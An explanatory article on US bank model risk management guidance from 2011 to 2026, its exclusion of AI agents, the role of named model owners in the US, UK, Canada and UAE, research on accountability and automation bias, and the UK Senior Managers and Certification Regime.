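# Named human owners for deployed AI: what bank model risk rules offer for AI agents

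## Bank model rules from 2011 to 2026, and the AI agents they leave out

Model risk management is the set of policies, roles and checks a bank uses to control its reliance on quantitative models. Banks use models to approve loans, value securities, set reserves and look for fraud, and a bad model can cost a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. In April 2011, US federal supervisors issued guidance on the practice. They expected a bank to give each model an accountable owner, have people outside the development team check it, and keep a list of all its models. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a shorter text that leaves out AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents still raise the question of who is accountable when something goes wrong, which the role of model owner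 exists to settle.

### Two sources of model risk

Take a bank that makes personal loans. A model estimates each applicant's probability of default, the chance that the borrower will stop repaying, from income, existing debts and payment history. The bank then works out what it expects to lose on the loan:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover, and exposure is the amount outstanding when the borrower defaults. For example, if a borrower has a 4% chance of defaulting on a $20,000 loan and the bank would recover half the debt, the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $400. The bank makes the loan and charges enough interest to cover that loss and its other costs.

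Now suppose that the true probability is 8%. The expected loss is $800, and over 10,000 such loans the bank faces losses of $8 million where it had planned for $4 million. Perhaps a programmer made a mistake, or the data came only from years of low unemployment. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) lists this as the first source of model risk: the model has "fundamental errors", which can enter anywhere from design to implementation. (The Federal Reserve is the US central bank; the OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

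The second source is misuse of a sound model. A bank might use a model built on salaried borrowers to lend to self-employed people. It may do so on purpose, to enter a new market, or without noticing, as its customers change. Misuse can also be subtler. The OCC's handbook for examiners, *Model Risk Management* (2021), distinguishes between ranking borrowers correctly and predicting their default rates correctly. A model can put every applicant in the right order and still state each probability of default at half its true value. The bank could safely use that model to turn away the riskiest tenth of applicants, but if it used the same probabilities to set interest rates, it would underprice every loan. Testing the model against its original purpose would find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in how the lending department uses the output. Someone therefore has to be responsible for how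 a model is used as well as how it is built.

The two agencies defined model risk as the "potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs", which covers both cases. Under this definition, the harm comes through a decision, so an estimate that nobody acts on costs the bank only the expense of producing it.

### The 2011 guidance in outline

On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued the guidance as SR 11-7, and the OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2011-12. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. Earlier supervisory papers had dealt mostly with validation, the checking of models. The 2011 text covered the whole life of a model, on the principle that "model risk should be treated like other risks", as Mark Levonian, a senior official, put it in the OCC's announcement (2011).

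The 2011 text defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A model has three components, which take in data and assumptions, turn them into estimates, and report the estimates as useful business information. The inputs may be qualitative, even one expert's judgement, as long as the output is a quantity. The default model easily fits this definition because it turns payment histories into a probability, which is reported to whoever decides on the loan.

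The guidance has three parts. Under development and use, the builders state the model's purpose, justify its data and method, and test it on a wide range of inputs, including extreme values. For the lending bank, this means recording that the model is for salaried applicants and testing how it performs in a recession. Under validation, people with no stake in the result check whether the model works as intended. Governance covers the policies, the assignment of roles (including the model owner's), the list of models, and the authority to restrict a model's use.

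Banks commonly arrange these roles in three lines of defense. OCC examiners found this arrangement in many banks, though only some had adopted it formally. The first line is the business units that create a risk, the second is a risk function independent of those units, and the third is internal audit, which gives independent assurance. In the example, the lending department uses the default model and is accountable for it, the risk staff test it and can limit its use, and the auditors check whether both groups did their work. The 2011 guidance divides the roles in much the same way but labels them ownership, controls, and compliance, and treats internal audit separately.

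None of this was a regulation, but the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied the text, told all banking organizations to make their policies consistent with its "supervisory expectations", and banks spent heavily on doing so. The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), reports industry complaints that the guidance was more prescriptive in practice than its drafters had intended, especially for community banks. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

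### What changed on 17 April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued the replacement together, as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinds the examiners' handbook, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. An OCC news release (2026) describes the change as part of a wider effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" on banks.

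The definition of a model became narrower. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method and drops "mathematical" from the list of theories that a model may apply. The agencies also excluded simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The lending bank's default model still counts as a model, but a rule that refuses anyone with an unpaid court judgment does not. That exclusion changes little for the bank, since the OCC's 2021 handbook already didn't treat most tools of that kind as models.

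The definition of model risk also narrowed slightly. The 2011 definition covered "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation, while the 2026 definition covers "adverse financial consequences". If a model wrongly rejects an applicant, the new definition counts only the bank's financial loss from the mistake.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and to smaller banks only if their models are unusually numerous, complex or risky. Orrick gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion, but the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter contains no dollar figure. The letter applied to every banking organization the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to the organization's size and use of models.

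Much of the new text concerns materiality, which the 2011 rules covered in one paragraph. A model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions, measured for instance by the size of the portfolio involved. On purpose, a model generally ranks higher if it helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk. The bank then considers materiality together with inherent risk, which grows with the model's complexity, its assumptions and the weaknesses of its data. A model that predicts defaults across the whole loan book is material in both exposure and purpose, and calls for rigorous oversight. For a model that forecasts how much cash one branch will need, the bank may decide only to record the model, monitor its performance and watch for growth in its use.

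The new guidance differs most from the old in its legal force. It sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under footnote 1, supervisors may still act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". An examiner who finds that the lending bank keeps no list of its models cannot fault it for departing from the guidance. But if the default model has understated losses for two years, nobody has checked it and the reserves are now too thin, the examiner can treat that as an unsafe practice. How much this matters will depend on how early supervisors are willing to call such a problem unsafe or unsound, and the guidance gives them no test for deciding. Separately from the guidance, federal capital rules require some banks to validate particular models.

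### Footnote 3

The agencies exclude AI agents in another footnote, attached to the definition of a model. They write that "Generative AI and agentic AI models are novel and rapidly evolving" and are therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". (Generative AI produces text, images or code; agentic AI is the technology of AI agents.) For "any tools, processes, or systems" that the document does not cover, a bank's "risk management and governance practices should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". The principles still apply to traditional statistical and quantitative models and to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models". The guidance therefore covers a default model that uses machine learning, but not a chatbot that summarizes loan files or an agent that processes them.

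The 2011 guidance had a similar fallback in a footnote, where the agencies wrote that approaches too qualitative to count as models "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". The new wording is less demanding. It leaves each bank to decide which controls are appropriate, and it drops the word "rigorous". Examiners also lost more specific material on AI when the handbook was repealed, on the same day that agents fell outside the guidance. In the handbook, the OCC had said that some AI might meet the definition of a model and that controls should match the risk whether it did or not. It had also described what sound management of AI typically includes, such as a list of AI uses and clear limits on each.

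Bankers have read the footnote in two ways, both set out by contributors to American Banker. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that it leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* disputes the common view that regulators are stepping back, and argues that the technology moves too fast for any fixed framework. The footnote's wording supports the second article's view of the regulators' motive, but the first is right about the practical effect, because the April text contains none of the controls an agent needs. The agencies promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but had not yet done so by 9 July 2026, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). In November, the OCC (2026) gave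 its examiners a separate framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems.

### The same loan, handled by a model and by an agent

A model returns an estimate, which a person or a fixed rule then uses. In the lending example, the model returns 4%. A loan officer uses that figure to approve the loan, or a program automatically approves every application below 5%. Even in the automated version, someone at the bank chose the threshold in advance, and the only possible outcomes are approval, refusal, and perhaps referral to a person.

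An agent chooses actions and carries them out. When the bank tells it to handle the application, it reads the documents, writes to the applicant for a missing payslip, orders a credit report and runs the default model. It finds the risk too high for $20,000, so it offers $12,000, records the contract and releases the money. No employee specified that sequence. As Advaith Nila Narayanan and Sriram Nagaraj explain in *Recursive Governance* (2026), an agent picks its tools while it runs and may do the same task differently another time, because every step of its reasoning involves chance. Given a second application with identical papers, it might phone the applicant instead of writing, or offer the full $20,000.

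AI agents differ from advisory models in their power to act, and technical sophistication has little to do with the difference. *Belief at Risk* (2026) distinguishes a large AI model that gives advice through a chat window from the same model in an agentic system, where it can write files, send messages and trigger workflows. The OCC notes in its November framework that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

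Agency also comes in degrees. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a scale of autonomy from 1, where a human approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The levels in between cover systems that act unless someone steps in before a time limit, systems whose logs a person reads once a day, and systems that refer only exceptions to a person. They score potential harm separately, from 1 to 10. A system whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker with real authority scores 5, while one that can write directly to a credit-decision engine without human confirmation scores 10. If an officer must approve each letter, offer and payment, the lending agent is close to a model that also prepares paperwork. Without those approvals, the same software belongs at the top of both scales.

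This shift changes both sources of model risk, errors and misuse. An officer may notice that the default model's estimate looks odd before it leads to a loss, but the agent's mistake may be the payment itself. In the 2011 guidance, the people who misuse a model are its users, such as a manager who applies it to the self-employed. The lending agent is itself a user of the default model, and it can make the manager's mistake without any manager knowing. Within a single loan, the April guidance still covers the default model but not the agent that decides when to run it and what to do with the answer.

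Some of the older tools can be extended to cover this. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, adapt the expected-loss formula to a single agent. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", the counterpart of exposure. The reach of an agent's permissions therefore matters as much as its accuracy. If, again with invented numbers, the lending agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an error costing $500 per loan, the expected harm is 50 cents when the error affects one loan and $5,000 when the agent writes it into a price table that governs 10,000 loans.

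Nagaraj and Lee also show a limit of the comparison with credit risk. When an action is irreversible and no review can catch it beforehand, detection and repair cannot replace prevention. For example, a bank cannot recall a customer's file that an agent has sent to a stranger, though it may recover a mistaken payment. This result assumes that review comes too late, and a bank changes that when it requires an officer to approve the action. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee leave fitting them to real deployments as an open problem.

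Narayanan and Nagaraj go further and argue that the old framework does not fit agents at all. They say its drafters had in mind models with "one owner, one input schema, and no ability to invoke one another". That is slightly unfair to the 2011 text, in which the agencies told banks to consider the dependencies among models and to test how one model's results affect others that rely on them. But those links changed only when somebody changed them. An agent can create a new link in the middle of a task, and the person responsible for the agent may learn of it only afterwards.

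## What a model owner is

A model owner is the person or department in a bank that is accountable for how well a model works and how the bank uses it. The owner may not have written any of the model's code. In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC gave this role "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" and left each bank to decide who should hold it. Supervisors in other countries also use the role, but they disagree about whether the owner must be an individual and which department the owner should come from.

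### Ownership, controls and compliance

Under section VI of the 2011 text, the business unit that uses a model owns it. If a lending department wants a model to predict loan defaults so that it can approve more loans, that department is generally responsible for the model's risk. The owner must make sure that the bank develops, implements and uses the model properly and within its own policies, and that the model has been validated and approved. The owner must also give validators the information they need and promptly report new models and changes to existing ones. Risk staff need these reports because they can't check changes they don't know about, and an analyst in the lending department can alter a model in an afternoon.

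Control staff measure the risk, set limits on a model's use and monitor those limits. They run the validation process and have the authority to restrict a model. They may let the business use a model before validation is complete, but only temporarily and under conditions, such as a deadline for finishing validation. Compliance means that owners and control staff follow the bank's policies and keep records to prove it. Internal auditors inspect those records.

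Under the 2011 text, the owner is therefore accountable for a model's performance, but other people monitor the model and have the power to restrict it. The agencies warned that business users are less likely to challenge a model when its results favor them. For example, a model that understates the risk of loan defaults lets a lending department approve more loans and meet its targets, and the department may take those results as evidence that the model is sound.

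In its 2021 handbook, the OCC gave owners a larger share of this work. It expected them to test their models during development and use, maintain processes for monitoring the risks of their unit's models, and set standards for recording the reasons for changes. Independent risk staff then tested the same models and controls.

### How supervisors define the role now

The guidance that the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies issued in April 2026 does not use the term "model owner". The agencies write that sound practices "delineate the individual(s) responsible for key activities" from development through validation and monitoring. They also recommend "well-defined accountability" but do not assign it to a particular role. A bank could follow this advice by naming a developer, a validator and an analyst who monitors the results, and still have nobody accountable for whether the lending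 department should be using the model. Banks that already have model owners can keep them.

British supervisors kept the role and assigned it to an individual. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), published in 2023, applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It defines the owner as "the individual accountable for a model's development, implementation and use". Owners must ensure that someone, who may be a user or developer, monitors the model's performance against the level of risk the board has accepted. They must also ensure that the model is in the right risk tier, which determines how closely the bank validates it, and that its entry in the bank's list of models is accurate.

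SS1/23 also makes a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. Regulators can hold this executive personally to account under the UK's senior managers regime. The executive sets policies, assigns roles, secures staff and systems, and ensures that validation is independent. The Prudential Regulation Authority specifies that this appointment does not reduce the responsibilities of the owners, developers and users of individual models. If a lending department uses a model on the wrong customers, the model's owner has to answer for the misuse, and the executive has to answer for it if the bank has no procedure for noticing such misuse.

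Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, defines the owner more loosely. Under its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027, the owner is the "unit(s) or individual(s)" responsible for coordinating a model's development, deployment, monitoring and paperwork. That is closer to a project manager than to someone accountable for the outcome. A separate approver, often a committee, decides whether to approve the model. The guideline also covers AI, and owners who propose an AI model should consider how explainable it needs to be and whether an autonomous model needs alternative controls. OSFI expects banks to record an owner for every model they identify, even one whose risk is negligible.

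The Central Bank of the UAE's *Model Ownership* is the strictest of these rules on who may own a model. It requires every model to have a sufficiently senior owner inside the institution "at all times". The risk department must own risk models that involve statistical calibration, which would include the default model, and business lines may not own them because of the conflict of interest. In American practice, by contrast, the OCC found that owners were typically in business units.

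A model owner in the lending department knows how loan officers use the model and can tell them to stop using it, but may gain from lenient estimates. An owner in the risk department has less to gain from lenient estimates but is further from the daily decisions. The bank must also find validators who are independent of that owner, and it would normally draw them from the risk department.

### One mortgage model and its roles

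Suppose a bank buys a model from a vendor to estimate the probability that a mortgage borrower will default within two years. The home lending department uses it to decide on applications and set interest rates. The servicing department, which collects payments, uses it every month to choose which existing borrowers to phone before they fall behind. The bank might fill the roles as follows.

| Role | Who holds it | What they answer for |
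|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of home lending | The model's proper use and performance in the bank |
| Developer | The vendor's statisticians, and bank analysts who adapt the model | Sound design and testing |
| Vendor | The company that sells the model | What its contract promises, such as test results, known limits and updates |
| User | Loan officers and servicing staff | Keeping to the model's purpose and allowing for its limits |
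| Validator | A specialist who had no part in choosing or adapting the model | An unbiased opinion on whether it suits each use |
| Risk executive | The chief risk officer | The bank-wide policies, roles and checks |

One person can hold more than one of these roles. Under the British rules, an owner may also be the developer or a user, but a validator must not take part in developing the model or have a stake in whether the bank approves it.

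The bank cannot make the vendor the owner. The UAE's rule requires an internal owner, and the Prudential Regulation Authority holds a bank's board and senior management ultimately responsible for model risk, even for models bought from outside. Under the 2011 US guidance, the bank had to obtain evidence from the vendor about the model's design and limits, validate its own use of the product, and plan in case the vendor stopped supporting it. When vendors treat their code as proprietary, as they often do, the validator has to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the estimates move and on comparing the results with those of other models. The head of home lending therefore answers for a model whose inner workings no one in the bank can fully inspect.

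Ownership becomes disputed when the two departments want different things. Suppose the vendor releases a new version that ranks borrowers more accurately but underestimates every probability by a third. The servicing department wants the update because it phones the thousand riskiest borrowers and needs only the ranking. The lending department uses the probabilities to set interest rates, and would plan for $6 million in losses on new loans when the actual losses will be $9 million. The head of home lending would be right to refuse the update, but the servicing department would then have to work with a less accurate ranking because of a problem that does not affect it.

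The 2011 guidance partly solves this problem. A bank should list a variation of a model as a separate model if it needs separate validation, and cross-reference the two. The bank could keep the old version for lending and adopt the new one for servicing, with an owner for each. But the two departments would still share a vendor contract and a supply of customer data, and if the data went wrong, each owner could reasonably expect the other to deal with it. Giving both versions to the risk department would make one owner responsible, but that owner would run neither lending nor servicing.

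A second dispute concerns use. Suppose a servicing manager starts using the model for home-equity loans, which nobody has tested it on. In the British scheme, the manager is accountable as a user for keeping to the model's purpose, and the head of home lending is accountable as owner for the model's use. She is accountable for that use across the whole bank, but she has authority only over her own department and may not know what servicing staff are doing. The bank can fix this by letting her withdraw other departments' access to the model, or by giving the servicing department its own owner.

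Banks do run into such problems, and AI has added to them. In October 2025 the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together heads of model risk management from ten UK banks and building societies. Participants described AI systems that fall only partly under model risk management, so it is unclear who owns and monitors them. They also wanted to know whether the business, the model risk team or specialist validators should do the testing. Many AI teams and vendors, they said, come from outside banking and don't know its controls. Oliver Wyman published only a short summary of the private discussion, which is evidence that some banks have the problem but doesn't show how many.

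### Three senses of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean having a task, answering for a result, or being legally liable. A bank employee who is asked who is responsible for the mortgage model could therefore correctly name the analyst who writes its monthly performance report, the head of home lending, or the bank itself.

If the analyst skips the report, she has failed at her task, but she does not have to explain why the bank lent too cheaply. The head of home lending does, because she is responsible for the result. When losses run $3 million above plan, her superiors will ask her why. "The analyst never sent the report" will be a weak excuse, because the head of home lending was supposed to make sure that somebody produced it. The Central Bank of the UAE says explicitly that an owner is not responsible for carrying out every step in a model's life, but must ensure that others carry them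 out.

Naming a model owner under the US guidance did not in itself make that person legally liable, since the guidance was never law. The employer could still hold the owner accountable through pay, promotion and dismissal. If a model leads a bank to refuse applicants of one ethnic group more often without good reason, the bank may have broken fair lending law, whoever owns the model internally.

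Banks can confuse these senses in two ways. A bank that has assigned every task may believe it has settled who is accountable, and the 2026 US guidance makes that mistake easier because it calls for banks to name people for activities. The opposite mistake is to list one executive as the owner of 400 models. That executive formally answers for all of them, but unless someone is assigned to monitor each model, the executive will hear about most problems after the losses have occurred.

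### A department or a named person

The 2011 guidance does not specify whether an owner must be an individual. It recommends that a bank's list of models include the names of the people responsible for development and validation, but it does not mention the owner's name. The British text requires the owner to be an individual, while the Canadian guideline also allows owners that are not individuals.

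If a model's owner is a department of twenty people and the monthly report shows too many missed payments, each person can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. A named owner knows that the problem is theirs to deal with, and the validator knows whom to call. There is still a reasonable case for a department, because it doesn't resign or go on vacation, and for a complicated model there may be no single employee who knows both the statistics and the business.

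Corey Minard and Julie DeMuth Mellendorf (2026) argue in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, published by the consultancy Crowe, that AI touches so many parts of a company that only distributed accountability can work, with explicit duties for business, risk, legal, technology and compliance staff. This is a convincing argument against making one person responsible for all of a company's AI risk, which bank supervisors don't propose either. Even the British executive is responsible for the framework and leaves individual models to their owners. The argument is much weaker against having one owner for each model, because when departments share the duties, the legal and technology teams can each believe the other has approved a change, and somebody still has to notice.

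But a named person can leave. Suppose the head of home lending resigns in March and the bank's list still shows her name in April, when the vendor writes to her about a fault in the model. The message goes to a closed mailbox, even though the model still has an owner on paper. The UAE requires an owner "at all times", which rules out such a gap. In the 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to cover continuity in their policies on roles, and to document models well enough for someone unfamiliar with them to understand them. The OCC later added succession planning for technical staff. None of these texts describes how one owner should hand over to the next.

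A practical solution is to attach ownership to a post and record who holds it. A deputy takes over on the day the owner leaves, and the permanent successor formally accepts the model after reading its known limits, the validators' unresolved findings and any temporary exceptions. The successor should be able to restrict the model before accepting it, because she will answer for someone else's choices.

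### The case for named ownership

Supervisors list an owner's duties without arguing at length for having an owner. The case for a named owner can nevertheless be put as an argument with five premises:

1. The bank lists everything it has deployed, with a named owner for each item.
2. The owner has a reason to act when something goes wrong.
3. The owner learns of the trouble in time.
4. The owner has the authority to limit or stop the system.
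5. Someone independent checks the owner's work.

If all five are true, someone who is able and wants to deal with a fault will learn about it, and somebody else will notice if that person does nothing. Named ownership should then reduce the harm from faulty or misused systems.

The first four premises must all hold, and any of them could fail for the mortgage model. The list may omit the servicing department's use of the model on home-equity loans, so that nobody owns that use. The head of home lending may earn a bonus on loan volume and prefer not to question low estimates. She may need two years of default data to be sure that the probabilities are wrong, and by then the bank will have made thousands of underpriced loans. For models that forecast this far ahead, the 2011 guidance recommends "early warning" measures, such as a count of missed payments in the first few months. She may also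 see the misuse in servicing but be unable to stop it. If each premise held independently in 90% of cases, all four would hold in only about 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

The fifth premise can make up for failures in the others. Auditors can find a use that is missing from the list, and a validator can report low estimates that suit the owner. This works only if the bank gives them enough standing to force a change, which supervisors call effective challenge.

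Naming an owner on a list directly supplies only part of the first premise. Supporters expect it to help with the second too, because people take more care over something they will have to answer for. The third and fourth depend on what else the bank gives the owner. The 2011 text helps less with these than its phrase "ultimate accountability" suggests, because it assigns monitoring and the authority to restrict models to control staff. This is workable for the mortgage model, since the owner can read the monthly report, call the risk department and have the model restricted the same week, with little extra damage in the meantime. An agent that approves loans and releases the money can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone makes that call, so its owner needs warnings within minutes and a way to stop it without asking another department.

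## Whether naming a responsible person changes behaviour

The case for a named owner assumes that accountability makes people more careful. Psychologists have tested this idea in the laboratory, and since 2016 the UK has applied it to senior bankers, whom regulators can fine personally. The results give it some support, but accountability made no difference in some experiments and worsened judgment in others. Most of the evidence from banks is self-reported by bankers.

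### Experiments with automated aids

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to make two kinds of error when working with an automated aid. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission when they follow the aid's advice even though better evidence shows it is wrong. The owner of an AI agent is exposed to this bias whenever she relies on the agent's own reports or on software that monitors the agent.

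In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people fail to catch an automated aid's mistakes. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, tracking a moving target with a joystick and pressing buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events, and Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but the instruments never were. On six of the 100 events the aid stayed silent. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. They still did better overall than the students without the aid, with about 89 correct responses against 84. The aid was usually right, which helps to explain why students relied on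 it even when it was wrong.

In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that accountability reduced these errors when students had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, cites this result and a later one by Shah and Bliss. In their study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students performed a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Wilkins also notes that little research of this kind exists. Studies with AI systems are rarer still, and some don't measure these errors. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) gave 40 people a task in which control was divided more evenly between the person and an AI system. Accountable participants shared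 more resources, but this is weak evidence of whether they would have caught the system's mistakes.

Professional pilots responded differently from students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots in a flight simulator that they would be accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, whatever they had been told. The researchers found this only when they re-examined the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely both to check their instruments and to feel responsible for the result. Pilots also answer for their flying every working day, so the experimenters' instruction may have added nothing. Similarly, listing a senior banker as an agent's owner may change little if she already expects to answer for her department, or if she regards the list as a formality.

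### Answering for a process or for an outcome

The effect of accountability depends largely on what people have to answer for, and to whom. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of experiments and found that accountability can weaken a bias, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. They concluded that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached their decision and whose opinion they do not know.

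When people know what the people they answer to want to hear, they may supply it. *Do the Right Thing* reports that, in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability could lead staff of several advertising agencies to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. Hall (2015), in a review of later research, lists other drawbacks of accountability, including wasted resources and flawed staff appraisals. If a head of lending reports only to an executive with a target for loan growth, naming her as the owner of a lending agent might make her defend its approvals more firmly.

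Under outcome accountability, the owner of a lending agent answers for losses on the loans. Under process accountability, she answers for how she supervised the agent, such as whether she read the error reports and followed up on unusual ones. Losses depend partly on luck, so an owner can supervise well and still have heavy losses because unemployment rises, or avoid losses despite supervising badly. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe a body of experiments that favors process accountability, but they argue that this research neglects the relationship between the people who judge and the people they judge.

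The advantage of holding people accountable for their process also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability improved judgments in the simpler tasks, where each cue counted separately, but not in the more complex ones, where the meaning of one cue depended on another. Supervising an agent seems closer to the complex tasks, since a $12,000 payment may be normal for one customer and alarming for another. An owner who can satisfy her superiors by completing a monthly checklist may stop looking for problems that are not on it. A bank could reduce that risk by reviewing both her checks and the agent's errors.

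### The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime

Few senior bankers faced personal consequences for the financial crisis of 2008. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that they had escaped by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, and wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed in March 2016 for banks, and later for insurers and most other financial firms. It is run by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets.

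The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works. A bank's most senior people need a regulator's approval before taking up their posts. Each has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what he or she answers for, and the bank maps who holds which responsibility. The regulators prescribe some of these responsibilities, such as outsourcing, so that the bank cannot leave them unassigned. Below this group is a larger tier of staff who could do serious harm, and the bank itself must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. When senior people move, the new employer must obtain references covering the previous six years. Separate rules on pay let a bank withhold deferred bonuses or recover money already paid.

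Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the regulators' rules. This is mostly process accountability. If a breach occurs in a manager's area, the regulator asks what the manager knew, what they did about it, and whether a competent person in the same post could reasonably have done the same. The regulator can fine a manager who did not take reasonable steps.

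This duty applies to the executive in charge of a British bank's model risk framework, but the owner of a single model may be too junior to have it. Such an owner would still have to follow the basic conduct rules, which require all financial services staff to act with integrity, skill and care. Evidence about the regime therefore concerns people near the top of a bank, who have more power and more to lose than many owners of AI agents would.

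### What the regime has changed in banks

In the PRA's survey for its 2020 evaluation, 94% of senior managers said that the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the people who administered it in their firms. The PRA advised caution about these results, acknowledging that firms were answering their own regulator. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that about 120 of some 1,500 firms responded. In an earlier survey by the trade association UK Finance, described in the Mondaq article *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, 60 senior managers at 25 institutions reported more caution about risk. UK Finance found less evidence of change among other staff.

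The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, surveyed employees on whether their leaders took responsibility, "especially if things go wrong". Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees are better witnesses than executives because they have less reason to overstate how well executives behave. However, the mix of people surveyed changed over those years, and there was no comparison with banks outside the regime.

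Firms' records provide less evidence than their survey answers that the regime changed behaviour. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events after which they cut someone's variable pay, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added to the effect of its older pay rules. Firms must also tell regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. The PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers in about four and a half years, when there were roughly 7,850 senior posts, and called the number modest. The low number could reflect good conduct or a reluctance to record bad conduct.

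Fines have been rare too. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that the FCA opened 34 investigations between March 2016 and September 2020, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. By April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, by the law firm Macfarlanes. A rare penalty can still influence people if they believe they might receive it. Supervisors also use the regime without fining anyone, by asking a bank which senior manager will fix a problem. In 2019, about 70% of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

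The legal scholars Hickman and Brener (2025) interviewed people who had worked under the regime and found a more mixed picture. In *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, they report that interviewees generally agreed that accountability and the recording of decisions had improved, but disagreed about whether banks' culture had. Interviewees also thought that firms had worked hard on the regime at first and that regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere. In the earlier *Reforming Bank Culture*, Hickman (2023) judged the regime fit for its purpose in principle but inadequate in practice.

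Australia introduced a similar regime in 2018. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, surveyed executives and their subordinates and held 41 interviews across 15 organizations. They found that executives felt more accountable and managed risk more diligently. The study is better evidence than the British surveys because it is independent of the regulator and includes subordinates, but it too relies on what people inside the firms reported. Personal accountability probably made executives more attentive and better at keeping records, but how much harm this prevented is unknown, because none of this work compares losses or misconduct at similar banks with and without such a regime.

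### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and both regulators proposed to simplify the regime. They aim to halve its burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. The regulators published the first changes on 22 April 2026, in the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) and the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). These affect areas such as criminal record checks, references, temporary appointments and statements of responsibilities. Most took effect two days later, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) gives 10 July and 1 September as the dates for the rest.

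Larger changes need an act of Parliament. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to remove the legal requirement to certify the second tier of staff each year and let regulators decide what should replace it. For some senior posts, a bank could notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval, but the managers' duties would stay the same. Several firms and trade bodies told the government that the yearly certificate had become a formality, while a minority feared that dropping it would weaken accountability below the top level.

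The government plans to keep tying each responsibility to a named person, but to remove some of the supporting documents. That seems sensible, since nobody has shown that the yearly certificates change behaviour. The risk is in the second tier, where many owners of individual models and agents would probably fall.

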